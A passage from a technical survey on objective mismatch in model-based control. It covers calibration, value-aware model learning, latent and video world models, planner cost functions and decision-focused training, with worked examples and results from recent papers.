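Suppose a robot has recorded 10,000 steps, of which 20 were on a narrow ledge. It fell on ten of those 20 steps and never fell elsewhere. A model that does not distinguish the ledge from other ground gives every step a 0.1% chance of a fall. This model is perfectly calibrated on the data, and its excess log loss is only 0.0065. Now suppose the robot can reach its goal by one step on the ledge or by a detour. The detour adds a loss of 3, and a fall adds a loss of 100. The model predicts an average loss of 0.1 from falls on the ledge, so the planner chooses the ledge. The true average loss is 50. The ledge made up 0.2% of the recorded steps, but the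 robot now crosses it on every trip.

A calibrated dynamics model therefore does not guarantee good plans. As with a single decision, calibration would have to hold separately for the situations and actions that the planner chooses. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) trains dynamics models on scores such as the CRPS over several predicted steps. This addresses the accumulation of errors more directly than one-step log loss does, but it provides no information about which states a future plan will visit.

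Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, quote a bound that separates prediction error from this shift. For rewards between 0 and 1, the model's error in a policy's expected return is at most

(γ/(1 − γ)²) · (√(2k) + 2√(2d)),

where k is the average excess log loss on the training data. The second quantity, d, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data, as the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state. Even with a perfect score on the data (k = 0), γ = 0.99 and d = 0.0001 give a bound of 280, when the largest possible error is 100. The bound guarantees almost nothing to a controller whose purpose is to improve on past behaviour.

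If the robot keeps recording data and retraining, a few falls will correct its model. But this may be too expensive or dangerous, and developers who have only a fixed dataset cannot collect new data. They can instead restrict the search for plans. *Back on Track* samples plans that resemble the collected actions, which reduces exploitation of the model's errors but does not eliminate it. Other methods penalize plans where the model is uncertain. Both approaches make the controller more cautious, so it may miss good plans that the data do not cover.

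### The experiments that named objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the wider problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Developers train a model for likelihood and then use it to earn reward, but improving likelihood does not always improve reward. The experiments used two simulated tasks: cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and half-cheetah, in which a two-legged robot runs. The controller used the cross-entropy method to plan with neural networks trained mostly on log loss.

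Lambert and colleagues compared validation likelihood with reward for 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models. They measured likelihood on expert runs, on the controller's own runs, and on data spread over the whole range of states. On expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, but on the widely spread data there was no clear trend. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports 0.07 as the lowest correlation on half-cheetah. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from measuring likelihood in states that a good controller seldom visits.

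The mismatch also appeared within single training runs. For cartpole models trained on widely spread data, reward and validation loss reached their best values at very different points in training. A developer who kept the version with the lowest validation loss would not have kept the best controller.

In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues adjusted the last layer of a good cartpole model, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the validation likelihood fell. The reward dropped from 176 to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions stayed similar except at one moment. This shows that a model can have a high likelihood and still contain an error that seriously harms control. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such errors, because the researchers searched for one.

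As a remedy, they also tried weighting each transition in proportion to e^(−d), where d is its distance from the nearest point on an expert run. This helped cartpole controllers learn from small datasets but made results more variable with large ones. Models trained only on points very close to the expert run did worse, because the controller strayed into states the model had not been trained on. The method also requires an expert run in advance, which would leave the controller much less to learn.

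### When better prediction brings better control

In some tasks, more accurate models do control better. *ε-WM* (2026) compared eleven models that all planned in the same way on a task where a robot's joints could fail. The rank correlation between accuracy over several steps and return was 0.75, and the most accurate model also earned the highest return. Planning can also help when the dynamics model has errors. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) planned with five networks trained on recorded transitions, and found that the learned reward was a bigger problem than the learned dynamics on a cheetah task. With the true reward, an intensive search earned 688, compared with 412 for a policy that imitated demonstrations. With a reward learned from human preferences, searching more intensively lowered the result from 377 to 255.

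Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, a paper about the magnetic control of a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma. They trained models on four datasets from a physics simulator, trained a control policy inside each model, and tested the policies in the original simulator.

| Variation in the training data | Prediction error across conditions | Test runs completed | Average share of a run reached |
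|---|---|---|---|
| Neither physics nor targets | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% |
| Physics | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% |
| Targets | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% |

The least accurate model led to the worst policy. Among the other three, the more accurate the model, the shorter its policy's average run. But each of these policies failed in only one run, and their averages differ only because of how early that run ended. With one trained policy per dataset, this is weak evidence that accuracy did any harm. The results on shift are clearer. As the narrowest dataset grew from 500 to 5,000 runs, the model's error fell from 0.345 to 0.135 under familiar conditions but rose from 0.960 to 1.060 under unfamiliar ones.

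Such findings differ partly because total error includes errors that don't affect any decision. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers describing the state are relevant to this task, and the other six describe distractions. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but the one with errors mainly in the distractions succeeded 97% of the time, while the other succeeded 37% of the time. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers.

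The experiment isolates the cause well, but the two kinds of error are harder to separate in practice than it suggests. The researchers added the errors artificially in 48 of the models, and they designed their planner to ignore the distractions. They also tried to estimate from a learned model which numbers mattered, and reported a negative result.

More accurate models should therefore help most when the developer measures accuracy in the states the controller visits and for the quantities that affect its costs. *DynSSM* (2026), a model of racing-car dynamics, achieved faster laps than its rivals though it did not have the lowest error on every prediction measure. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers working on generative world models have recently run into objective mismatch again but have not adopted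 the methods earlier researchers developed for it.

### Training the model to predict values

Wei and colleagues sort those methods, from 46 papers, into four families.

| Family | What changes in training | One reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution correction | Recorded transitions count more if the current policy is likely to produce them | Higher returns from less data on simulated robots |
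| Control as inference | The model and the policy optimise one shared objective derived from the return | Often much higher returns on robot tasks with rare rewards |
| Value equivalence | The model has to predict the values of the next states correctly | Gains with small networks or irrelevant inputs, little difference with large networks |
| Differentiable planning | Developers compute how the model's parameters affect the resulting decisions, and adjust the parameters accordingly | Gains when the model was small or the inputs included distractions |

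Value-aware model learning, introduced by Farahmand and colleagues in 2017, belongs to the third family. For each recorded transition, it compares the value of the observed next state with the expected value under the model, and minimises the average of

max over V of (V(s′) − E[V(ŝ)])².

The loss takes the maximum over a set of possible value functions because nobody knows the true one in advance. A later version uses the current estimate of the value function V instead. For a fixed V, the loss is proper but not strictly proper, because every model that gives the right expected value of V scores equally well.

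Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they predict the same expected next value for every policy and value function in the set. A small model can therefore be value equivalent to the true one while ignoring whatever does not affect these values. As the set grows, fewer models are value equivalent to the true one, until only the true one remains. Decision calibration also becomes stricter as the class of cost functions grows.

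If the set contains every function whose slope is at most 1, the largest difference in expected value is the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn the forecast into the true distribution. A loss based on it penalises small errors less than large ones. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents losses based on this kind of distance as a response to errors that compound over rollouts.

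Value-aware losses can make models too certain. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) trace this to the common shortcut of replacing the expectation E[V(ŝ)] with a single sample. The expected loss then includes the variance of V(ŝ), so the model can lower the loss by making its predictions less variable. The improper score that adds a forecast's variance to its squared error has the same flaw.

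Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of falling, and the value is 0 after a fall and 10 otherwise. A model gives falling a probability p, and its loss is the squared difference between the value of one outcome sampled from it and the value of the real outcome. The expected loss is then 10 + 80p, which is 18 at the true probability of 10% but only 10 when p is 0. Averaging the values of ten samples before taking the square reduces the bias, but the expected loss is still lowest at p = 5.6%.

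Voelcker and colleagues remove this bias by drawing at least two samples and subtracting an estimate of the variance. They call the corrected loss "calibrated", meaning that its minimum gives the right expected values, which differs from the calibration of a forecast. The correction is not enough for the loss used in MuZero, a game-playing system that trains its value function together with its model. With a stochastic model, that loss can still make the values of different successor states more alike, so they recommend training the value function separately. Deterministic models avoid the variance problem and can in principle predict the right expected value even in a random environment. In the example, such a model would predict an intermediate state with a value of 9.

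The correction improved value predictions in small random problems, except when the environment was nearly deterministic. It clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on three simulated humanoid tasks but made less difference on four simulated dog tasks. Probabilistic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, while a deterministic model with a value-aware loss did best on the humanoid tasks.

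Wei and colleagues report similarly mixed results for value-aware methods. The gains appear mostly when the model is too small or the state contains irrelevant information. This agrees with the theory for single decisions, where training on the decision loss helps when the model is misspecified. One related method, which trains the model to predict how changes in the policy affect the return, did no better than maximum likelihood on simulated robots, even with irrelevant inputs. Another, TD-MPC, did very well on 104 control tasks, but it also trains the model to predict rewards and its own internal states, so we can't credit its success to the value-aware loss alone.

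A model trained for one task's values may also be wrong about things that matter for another task, and Wei and colleagues call its usefulness in new tasks an open question. Ordinary dynamics models can sometimes transfer well. In *Precision at Speed* (2026), researchers trained models of a hydraulic excavator under three control objectives and then used each model for all three. On ordinary targets, every combination of model and objective followed the desired path to within about a centimetre on average. The choice of model mattered only under the most aggressive objective, where the model trained for it was slightly more accurate.

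## World models and trajectory generators: prediction quality and task success

A dynamics model for a walking robot predicts a short list of numbers, but many newer planners rely on generative models with much larger outputs, such as videos, compressed images or whole trajectories. Objective mismatch affects these models too, but their plans can also fail because the data lacks the situations that matter or because the planner minimises the wrong quantity. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly separate these causes.

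### What the models learn and how they choose actions

| Model | Training loss | Is the loss a proper score? | How the planner gets an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video world model, usually a diffusion model | Squared error in recovering clean video from noisy video | Strictly proper for the distribution of videos | Predict a video for each proposed plan and carry out the plan with the best one |
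| Latent world model in the JEPA style | Squared error in predicting a compressed version of the next image | Proper but not strictly proper if the compression is fixed, otherwise not proper | Search for actions whose predicted result is close to a compressed goal image |
| Trajectory generator, usually a diffusion model | Squared error in recovering clean trajectories from noisy ones | Strictly proper for the distribution of recorded trajectories | Sample a trajectory and carry out its first actions |

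Expected squared error is lowest when a model predicts the average outcome, but a diffusion model learns more than the average because it estimates the clean outcome from noisy copies. If an outcome is −1 or 1 with equal probability, its average is 0, but its average given a slightly noisy copy near 1 is almost 1. The correct averages for all noisy copies determine the whole distribution, so only the true distribution has the lowest expected loss.

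A second way to get actions from a video model is to generate a video of the finished task and estimate the actions that would produce it. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether such actions work by carrying them out.

In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one and an action. Most JEPA models make a single prediction with no spread, so training with squared error teaches them to predict the average next embedding. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a limitation when more than one future is possible.

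The limitation matters even for the planner's usual cost, the squared distance between the final embedding z and the embedding g of a goal image. If m is the average of z, the expected cost is

E‖z − g‖² = ‖m − g‖² + E‖z − m‖².

The model supplies only the first term, so the planner ignores risk. Suppose the goal is at 0. One plan always ends at 0.5, a squared distance of 0.25 from the goal. Another ends at −1 or 1 with equal probability, a squared distance of 1 either way. The model predicts the average, 0, for the second plan, so the planner chooses it. Terver and colleagues note that their benchmarks have deterministic dynamics, which limits the problem, and that replanning also helps. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes predicting a distribution over embeddings instead.

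If the encoder learns together with the predictor, the loss is no longer a proper score, because the model can change the outcomes it has to predict. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding makes the loss zero. Some developers avoid this collapse by keeping a pretrained encoder fixed, as in DINO-WM. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains both parts and adds a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing this penalty lowered the prediction error by four orders of magnitude, but success fell on every task.

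### Why log loss is a poor guide for images

A model whose samples are useless 99% of the time can have an excellent log loss. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) credits the argument to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a very good model p, a source of noise q, and the mixture

0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x).

The mixture's density at any image x is at least 0.01 · p(x), so its log loss exceeds the good model's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. The log losses of different models can differ by thousands, even for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The mixture could therefore score far better than a model whose samples all look right.

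Log loss is still strictly proper, but an excess of 4.6 is very large for a decision, even though it is small compared with the totals. At that excess, the earlier bound allows a regret of about three times the largest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. If the log losses of two image models differ by hundreds, the worse one is at least that far above the minimum, and the better one may be too. Neither model is likely to be close enough to the minimum for its log loss to protect decision makers.

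The noise would also ruin planning from samples. Suppose the noise contributes the same expected cost to every plan. An exact calculation would still rank the plans correctly, but the differences in their expected costs would shrink by a factor of 100. If the cost varies about as much from sample to sample as before, a planner would need roughly 10,000 times as many samples to rank plans as reliably.

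### Video models in closed-loop tests

Because of such problems, researchers increasingly judge world models by closed-loop tests, in which an agent acts on the predictions, observes the result and plans again. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that small modelling errors can accumulate in this setting and break control, and that comparing predictions with recorded videos may not reveal this.

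*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests image and video generators in a closed loop on four simulated tasks. A base policy, usually a model that processes images and text, proposes several plans. The world model generates what the agent would see under each plan, and the agent carries out the plan that scores best. The table gives success rates for three of the tasks. The last column covers generators that the researchers trained further on recorded actions and their results.

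| Task | Base policy alone | Best off-the-shelf generator | Best further-trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Find the place shown in a picture | 35.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Manipulate objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

World models clearly helped with recognition and probably with navigation. The gain in manipulation was only four episodes out of 200, so it may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view.

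They also found that attractive videos did not guarantee task success, and that controllability mattered more. Their measure of controllability is the similarity between the predicted and actual views after the same actions, so it measures prediction accuracy. Their measure of visual quality comes from two networks trained to match human preferences and does not depend on what actually happened. The result is therefore not evidence against accurate prediction. *WorldArena* (2026) similarly reports that two commercial video models, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, had the highest visual and aesthetic scores but showed limited improvement on metrics specific to robot tasks.

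Training on actions helped more than starting from a stronger video generator. Increasing the training examples from 400 to 80,000 improved recognition with the Wan2.1 generator from 60.3% to 63.3%. A newer version, pretrained on much more web video, did about equally well after 40,000 examples.

### Generators that copy the data's frequencies

A trajectory generator, such as the diffusion planner that Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns which sequences of states and actions are common in its data. Its training loss rewards matching how often those sequences occur, but they show what people or robots did in the past, which may not be what a new situation requires.

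Suppose a forklift drove down the main aisle of a warehouse on 99% of recorded trips and used a side aisle on the rest. The main aisle is now blocked. The planner's cost function accounts for the blockage, but the generator's inputs don't include it. A perfect generator proposes the side aisle 1% of the time, so there is about a 90% chance that ten samples will all use the blocked aisle. The planner needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance that at least one uses the side aisle. Better training would not help, because the generator already matches the true distribution.

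Guidance, a common remedy, steers sampling towards trajectories with a low predicted cost C. In the simplest version, the planner samples each trajectory in proportion to

p(trajectory) · e^(−βC),

where p is the generator's probability and β sets the strength of the guidance. If the blocked aisle costs 10 more than the side aisle, the two routes are equally likely at β = 0.46. In general, the side aisle becomes the more likely choice only if it saves more than ln 99/β.

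With a small β, the same formula keeps plans near the data because it leaves the generator's frequencies almost unchanged. This also suppresses rare manoeuvres, as in planners that sample actions similar to recorded ones.

Guidance has another flaw when outcomes depend on chance, because the generator produces the outcome together with the actions. Suppose half of the recorded trips used a shortcut that costs nothing 10% of the time and 100 otherwise, and the other half used a safe route that always costs 10. At β = 0.46, about 91% of guided samples use the shortcut, nearly all with the zero-cost outcome, even though the shortcut's expected cost is 90. A planner can avoid this mistake by taking only the actions from the generator and using a separate world model to average their cost over several possible outcomes.

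Zhang and colleagues tested a related setup, in which a diffusion policy proposed robot movements and a video model predicted their results. The success rate in manipulation rose from 24.0% with the diffusion policy alone to 44.7% with the best video model. The video models improved the stronger base policy much less, perhaps because its first proposal was wrong less often.

### Whether the planner's cost ranks plans correctly

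A planner that searches through actions needs a cost function that ranks better plans first. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) defines decision-metric alignment as the property that one plan has a lower latent cost than another exactly when its real cost is lower. Embeddings can contain all the information about a task without having this property, because the distances between them depend on how the encoder arranges that information.

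Wang and colleagues measure alignment in two ways. For Plan-Real Spearman, they draw 64 random action sequences for each of 30 start-goal pairs. They compute each sequence's latent cost with the model and its real cost in a simulator, then average the rank correlation between the two costs over the pairs. CEM-stage Spearman is the same comparison for plans from the beginning, middle and end of a cross-entropy method (CEM) search.

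Variants of LeWorldModel were trained for one pass through the data of PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Some variants had extra objectives, such as inferring the action from two successive embeddings, or inferring the demonstrator's next action from the current and goal embeddings. All variants used the same planner and cost function.

| Training objective | Plan-Real Spearman | Rank agreement at the start of the search | Rank agreement among the final 30 plans | Success |
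|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 49% |
| With inferred actions | 0.42 | 0.52 | −0.09 | 64% |
| With inferred actions and goal-directed actions | 0.41 | 0.54 | −0.01 | 93% |
| LeWorldModel without the Gaussian penalty | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 2% |

In the first three variants, a linear formula could recover the positions and speeds from the embeddings about equally well, so the differences in success did not come from missing information. Better rank agreement explains only part of the differences, because the second and third variants have almost the same Plan-Real Spearman but success rates 29 points apart. Wang and colleagues trained each variant once, so some of that gap may be due to random variation between training runs. With ten passes through the data, the third variant reached 98.7%, compared with 96% for LeWorldModel, which suggests that the extra objectives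 mainly speed up learning on this task.

They also tested a version that predicted rewards and values. Its targets used the wrong coordinates of the block, so we can't tell from this test whether value-aware training helps.

No variant ranked the final 30 plans much better than chance. Wang and colleagues give a bound that explains why this stage is difficult. Suppose the predicted embedding is always within ε of the real one, and the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between μ and L. The latent cost, here the unsquared distance, then satisfies

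μ · (real cost) − ε ≤ latent cost ≤ L · (real cost) + ε.

If μ = 1, L = 1.5 and ε = 0.1, a plan with a real cost of 1 is guaranteed to rank ahead only of plans that cost more than 1.7. As the search discards high-cost plans, the remaining ones soon become too close in cost for any such guarantee.

Terver and colleagues observed a related problem in a simulated robot arm that planned from images alone. The arm reached the area around its goal and then oscillated, because small movements there barely changed the embedding. Adding measurements of the arm's own position consistently improved success. *D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same stage of the search by training the model on the outcomes of executed plans, so that it learns to rank the last few candidates correctly.

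### Separating prediction errors from a bad planning cost

Researchers can test directly whether a failure came from wrong predictions or from the planner's cost function. They carry out each plan the planner considered in a simulator, then apply the cost function to the real final images rather than the predicted ones. If the planner now chooses well, wrong predictions caused the failure; otherwise, the cost function caused it.

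In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 128 plans per starting state for six combinations of model and task. In every combination, wrong predictions led to a bad choice in more states (28% to 94%) than the cost function did (at most 20%). Min and colleagues compared rankings of 300 plans and found that using the real final images raised LeWorldModel's rank correlation with real performance from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT, and from 0.46 to 0.98 on a task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the latent cost remained uninformative even with the real images.

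Lu and colleagues attribute most failures on Cube to predictions, which seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' findings. But Lu and colleagues examine only the single best plan, while Min and colleagues examine the whole ranking and the top 30. A cost function that is reliable only very close to the goal could explain both results.

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) tested a reproduction of LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms through a door. It reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Its predictions were good enough for planning, since even after 75 steps their error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. But the planner minimized the distance between embeddings, which stopped rising at a real distance of about 80 units and decreased slightly past 120. At those longer distances, the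 planner could reduce the embedding distance by moving away from the goal.

Singh kept the same model and changed only the cost function. When the cost function measured the distance between positions decoded linearly from the embeddings, success on distant goals rose to 88%. When it used a small network's estimate of the number of steps between two images, success rose to 98%. The network predicts straight-line distance less accurately, but its estimates are about 24% higher when the wall between the rooms separates the two positions.

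Prediction accuracy still mattered after this repair. The weights that LeWorldModel's developers released made less accurate predictions. With those weights, the position formula raised success from 14% to 70%, but the network raised it only to 34% because the predicted embeddings differed too much from real ones. Singh tested one simple environment with one training run per model, so the size of these gains may not carry over to other tasks. Lu and colleagues used 25-step plans, and Singh's planner worked well at that distance with the original cost function, so the main cause of failure may depend on how far away the goal is.

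A planner can also apply its cost at the wrong time step. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that if a planner replans before finishing a plan, a cost based on the final step evaluates a point the controller never reaches with that plan. They repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom by applying the cost at the last step carried out before replanning.

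### Which prediction errors change the choice

When prediction errors cause poor choices, reducing the total error may still not help. Lu and colleagues trained their models further in three ways, which gave 18 configurations. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the planner's choices on the development plans improved significantly in only seven. The error fell by 23% both for DINO-WM on PushT and for LeWorldModel on Cube, but on new test plans, the further training closed 57% of the gap between the planner's original choices and choices based on the real outcomes for DINO-WM, and only 8% for LeWorldModel.

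This happens because, as with the optimizer's curse, an error shared by all plans often leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the goal is at 0 and two plans end at 1 and 2. If the model predicts 1.6 and 2.6, both predictions are off by 0.6, but the planner still chooses the first plan. If it predicts 1.6 and 1.4, the errors are just as large, but the planner chooses the second. Near the goal, even a shared error can reverse the order. For example, shifting endpoints of −0.1 and 0.4 by −0.6 gives −0.7 and −0.2, so the second plan wrongly appears closer to the goal.

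Lu and colleagues therefore measure the error that remains in the predicted costs after the best possible rescaling and shift. If ĉ is a plan's predicted latent cost and c is its real latent cost, they choose a > 0 and b to minimize the largest value of |aĉ + b − c| among the plans. If D is that minimum, the chosen plan's real latent cost is at most 2D above the lowest one, by the same argument as for the earlier regret bounds. Across the 18 configurations, the reduction in a closely related measure had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in squared error, so squared error is a weaker but still useful guide.

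Min and colleagues found a similar pattern by artificially correcting parts of the error in four model families on four tasks. Error shared across plans was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those, correcting only the error that differed between plans led to better rankings and better top plans than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more squared error. Correcting only the shared error was never clearly better in that test, but correcting it worked better in a separate test of LeWorldModel on two tasks.

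Averaging several models reduces the errors that differ between them. Lu and colleagues propose scoring every plan with three separately trained versions of a model, then planning with the average score and a penalty for disagreement. On PushT, this raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 89.6% with a single version to 92.0%. A single version that searched three times as many plans succeeded 89.3% of the time. Across nine comparisons planned in advance, however, the average gain was only half a percentage point.

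### Missing data and the training loss

The world models that researchers use to test robot policies often learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they predict success too often. *ProWorld* (2026) compares predicted and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task. At a real success rate of 10%, its fitted lines give a predicted rate of 26% when the training data excludes failures and 19% when it includes them.

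More data from the states that a planner visits does not always help. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied planners that improve a plan by following the slope of its predicted cost. With DINO-WM, these planners found plans that had low predicted cost but failed in the simulator. The paper tested two kinds of further training. One added the planner's own plans and their actual outcomes to the training data. The other, adversarial training, slightly changed each recorded state and action in the direction that most increased the prediction error, then trained the model to predict the original outcome from the changed inputs.

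| Planner and training | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope-following, original model | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Slope-following, after training on the planner's own plans | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Slope-following, after adversarial training | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Cross-entropy method, original model | 92% | 92% | 82% |

Data from the planner's own plans helped on only one of the three tasks, so missing data was probably not the main problem on the other two. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions for recorded actions but does not control how predictions change when the actions change slightly, which is what a gradient-based planner uses to improve its plans. Adversarial training makes these changes smoother and leads to better plans, even though its training targets are slightly wrong for the altered actions.

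Lu and colleagues also found no detectable benefit from including executed plans in further training in any of their six combinations of model and task.

Squared error can distort the differences between plans in another way. Suppose the model predicts the direction of these differences imperfectly, with a cosine of k between the predicted and true directions. Min and colleagues show that if the predicted differences are g times as large as the true ones, their relative squared error is

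(1 − k²) + (g − k)².

For a positive k, the lowest value is at g = k, so a model that is unsure of the direction scores better by predicting more similar outcomes for different plans. On PushT, further training with squared error reduced g from 0.71 to 0.25 for predictions 20 model steps ahead but did not clearly improve the direction. This shrinkage does not necessarily change which plan looks best. A follow-up with 2,048 new starting states found no clear difference in the quality of choices between training objectives that shrink the predicted differences between plans and those that do not.

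## What happens when the cost is put into the training loss

Experiments only partly support the idea that models lead to costly decisions because their training loss ignores the cost. If that idea is right, adding the cost to the loss should help, most of all where mistakes are costly. Training on the cost has greatly improved models with clearly wrong assumptions. In more flexible models, it often changes the forecast where intended but hardly lowers the average cost, and one study of image classifiers found that it made them worse.

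### Training through the decision

In 1997 Bengio trained a neural network to predict financial prices, using the returns of the hedging strategy that relied on its predictions as the training criterion. *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017) turned this idea into a general method for probabilistic models. At each training step the model makes a forecast, a solver finds the Bayes action, and the observed outcome determines what that action costs. The optimiser then changes the model's parameters in the direction that would have lowered this cost.

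They first tried the method on a simulated stocking problem in which they knew the true distribution of demand. When the truth and the model were both linear, maximum likelihood led to the lowest cost. When the truth was nonlinear but the model was linear, maximum likelihood did very poorly and training on the cost did much better, as the theorems on misspecification predict. With a nonlinear model, training on the cost also did better, even when the model could represent the true distribution, because maximum likelihood needed more data to converge.

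The best-known result comes from more than eight years of data from an electrical grid. An operator schedules generation for each of the next 24 hours, and a unit of shortage costs 100 times as much as a unit of excess. The operator also faces a quadratic penalty for any mismatch and a limit on how fast generation can change. Compared with training on squared error, training on the cost made the predictions of demand less accurate but lowered the operator's cost by 38.6%. It also lowered the cost by 8.6% compared with a network that gave more weight to costly examples.

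Both networks modeled demand with Gaussian errors of constant variance, an assumption Donti and colleagues knew was wrong. With the two linear penalties alone, the best schedule for each hour would be the 99% quantile of demand, and such a Gaussian is likely to be badly wrong that far into the tail. The 38.6% gain therefore measures how well training on the cost can compensate for a poor model family. A model with more realistic tails might have achieved part of that gain without training on the cost.

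On a third task, charging and discharging a battery as electricity prices change, the average improvement ranged from 2% to 102% across four settings, but none was statistically significant. Results did vary less between runs when the network trained on the cost.

### Adding a decision loss to the energy score

Raeth and Ludwig apply the idea to generative models that produce samples. *Diffusion-DFL* (2025) had already trained a diffusion model on the cost of decisions made from its samples. Raeth and Ludwig keep the energy score and add the decision loss, which is the cost of the forecast's Bayes action a(F) at the observed outcome y:

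loss = (1 − w) · energy score + w · c(a(F), y), with 0 ≤ w < 1.

They first rescale the two parts to a similar size, so w = 0.5 gives them roughly equal influence.

The combined loss is strictly proper. The true distribution has a lower expected energy score than any other forecast, and no forecast has a lower expected decision loss, so only the true distribution minimises the expected weighted sum. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model and a perfect optimiser, adding the cost would therefore not change the final forecast. Any benefit must come from correcting errors that ordinary training leaves, so the method is a good test of the diagnosis.

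The optimiser needs to know how the decision loss changes when one of the samples y₁, …, y_M moves. The samples affect this loss only through the action, so the slope is a product of two factors. The first is how much a slightly higher action would have changed the cost at the observed outcome. The second is how much moving the sample changes the best action. At the best action, the slope of the average cost is zero, and differentiating this condition gives

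∂a/∂y_m = −c_ay(a, y_m) / (c_aa(a, y₁) + … + c_aa(a, y_M)),

where the subscripts stand for derivatives with respect to the action and the outcome.

For the wind farm, whose cost is −a + λ · (shortfall)², the formula simplifies. Let P(y) be production at wind speed y, and let K be the number of samples whose production falls short of the promise a. Moving one of these K samples changes the promise at a rate of P′(y)/K, and moving any other sample doesn't change it. The decision loss therefore influences the forecast mainly where production changes with wind speed, in moderate winds and around the speed at which turbines shut down. Between about 15 and 22 m/s, the turbines produce their maximum and P′ is almost zero.

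The slope of the decision loss is also zero when the best action is at its limit. Suppose λ = 5 and every sample predicts full production, so the operator promises full capacity. If the turbines then shut down, the cost is 4, whereas promising 10% of capacity would have kept it slightly below zero. But a small change to any one sample leaves the promise at full capacity, so the decision loss gives no correction. If each sample predicts either full production or a shutdown, more than 10% of them must predict a shutdown before the promise falls. The decision loss can therefore improve a forecast that already gives some weight to a shutdown, but only the energy score can correct one that misses that risk.

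Training on the cost is harder still when the decision is a choice between a few fixed options. The fruit grower either protects the trees or does not, so a small change in the forecast usually changes nothing. With L = 10, a forecast of 8% and a true probability of 12%, the grower's regret is 0.2, but the slope of the decision loss is zero, so it gives no direction for correcting the forecast. *PolyStepOR* (2026) describes the same difficulty in combinatorial problems and proposes a training method that needs no derivatives of the model, the solver or the cost. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) uses the gradient of an ordinary prediction loss to steer each update and get the model across the flat regions. Other methods replace the cost with a smooth approximation. Raeth and Ludwig avoid the problem by choosing tasks with continuous actions and smooth costs.

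Training also has to compute the action from a limited number of samples, which introduces a small bias. An action based on M samples scatters around the Bayes action of the full forecast and so tends to cost more on average. If this extra cost is smaller for some wrong forecast than for the truth, the wrong forecast can look better than it is. Raeth and Ludwig assume that the bias is at most C/M for every forecast, so the advantage of a wrong forecast is at most 2wC/M. Its expected energy score, on the other hand, adds at least (1 − w)/2 times its energy distance from the truth. The forecast that minimises the sampled loss must therefore lie within an energy distance of

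(4w/(1 − w)) · C/M

from the truth. The factor in front is 4 at w = 0.5 but 76 at w = 0.95, so the guarantee weakens as the decision loss takes over. The bias itself was small in practice. For models trained with w = 0.95 on a synthetic task, acting on ten samples raised the true expected cost by only 1.3%, and the benefit of the method was similar with 5, 10, 20 or 50 samples in training.

### What the added cost changed

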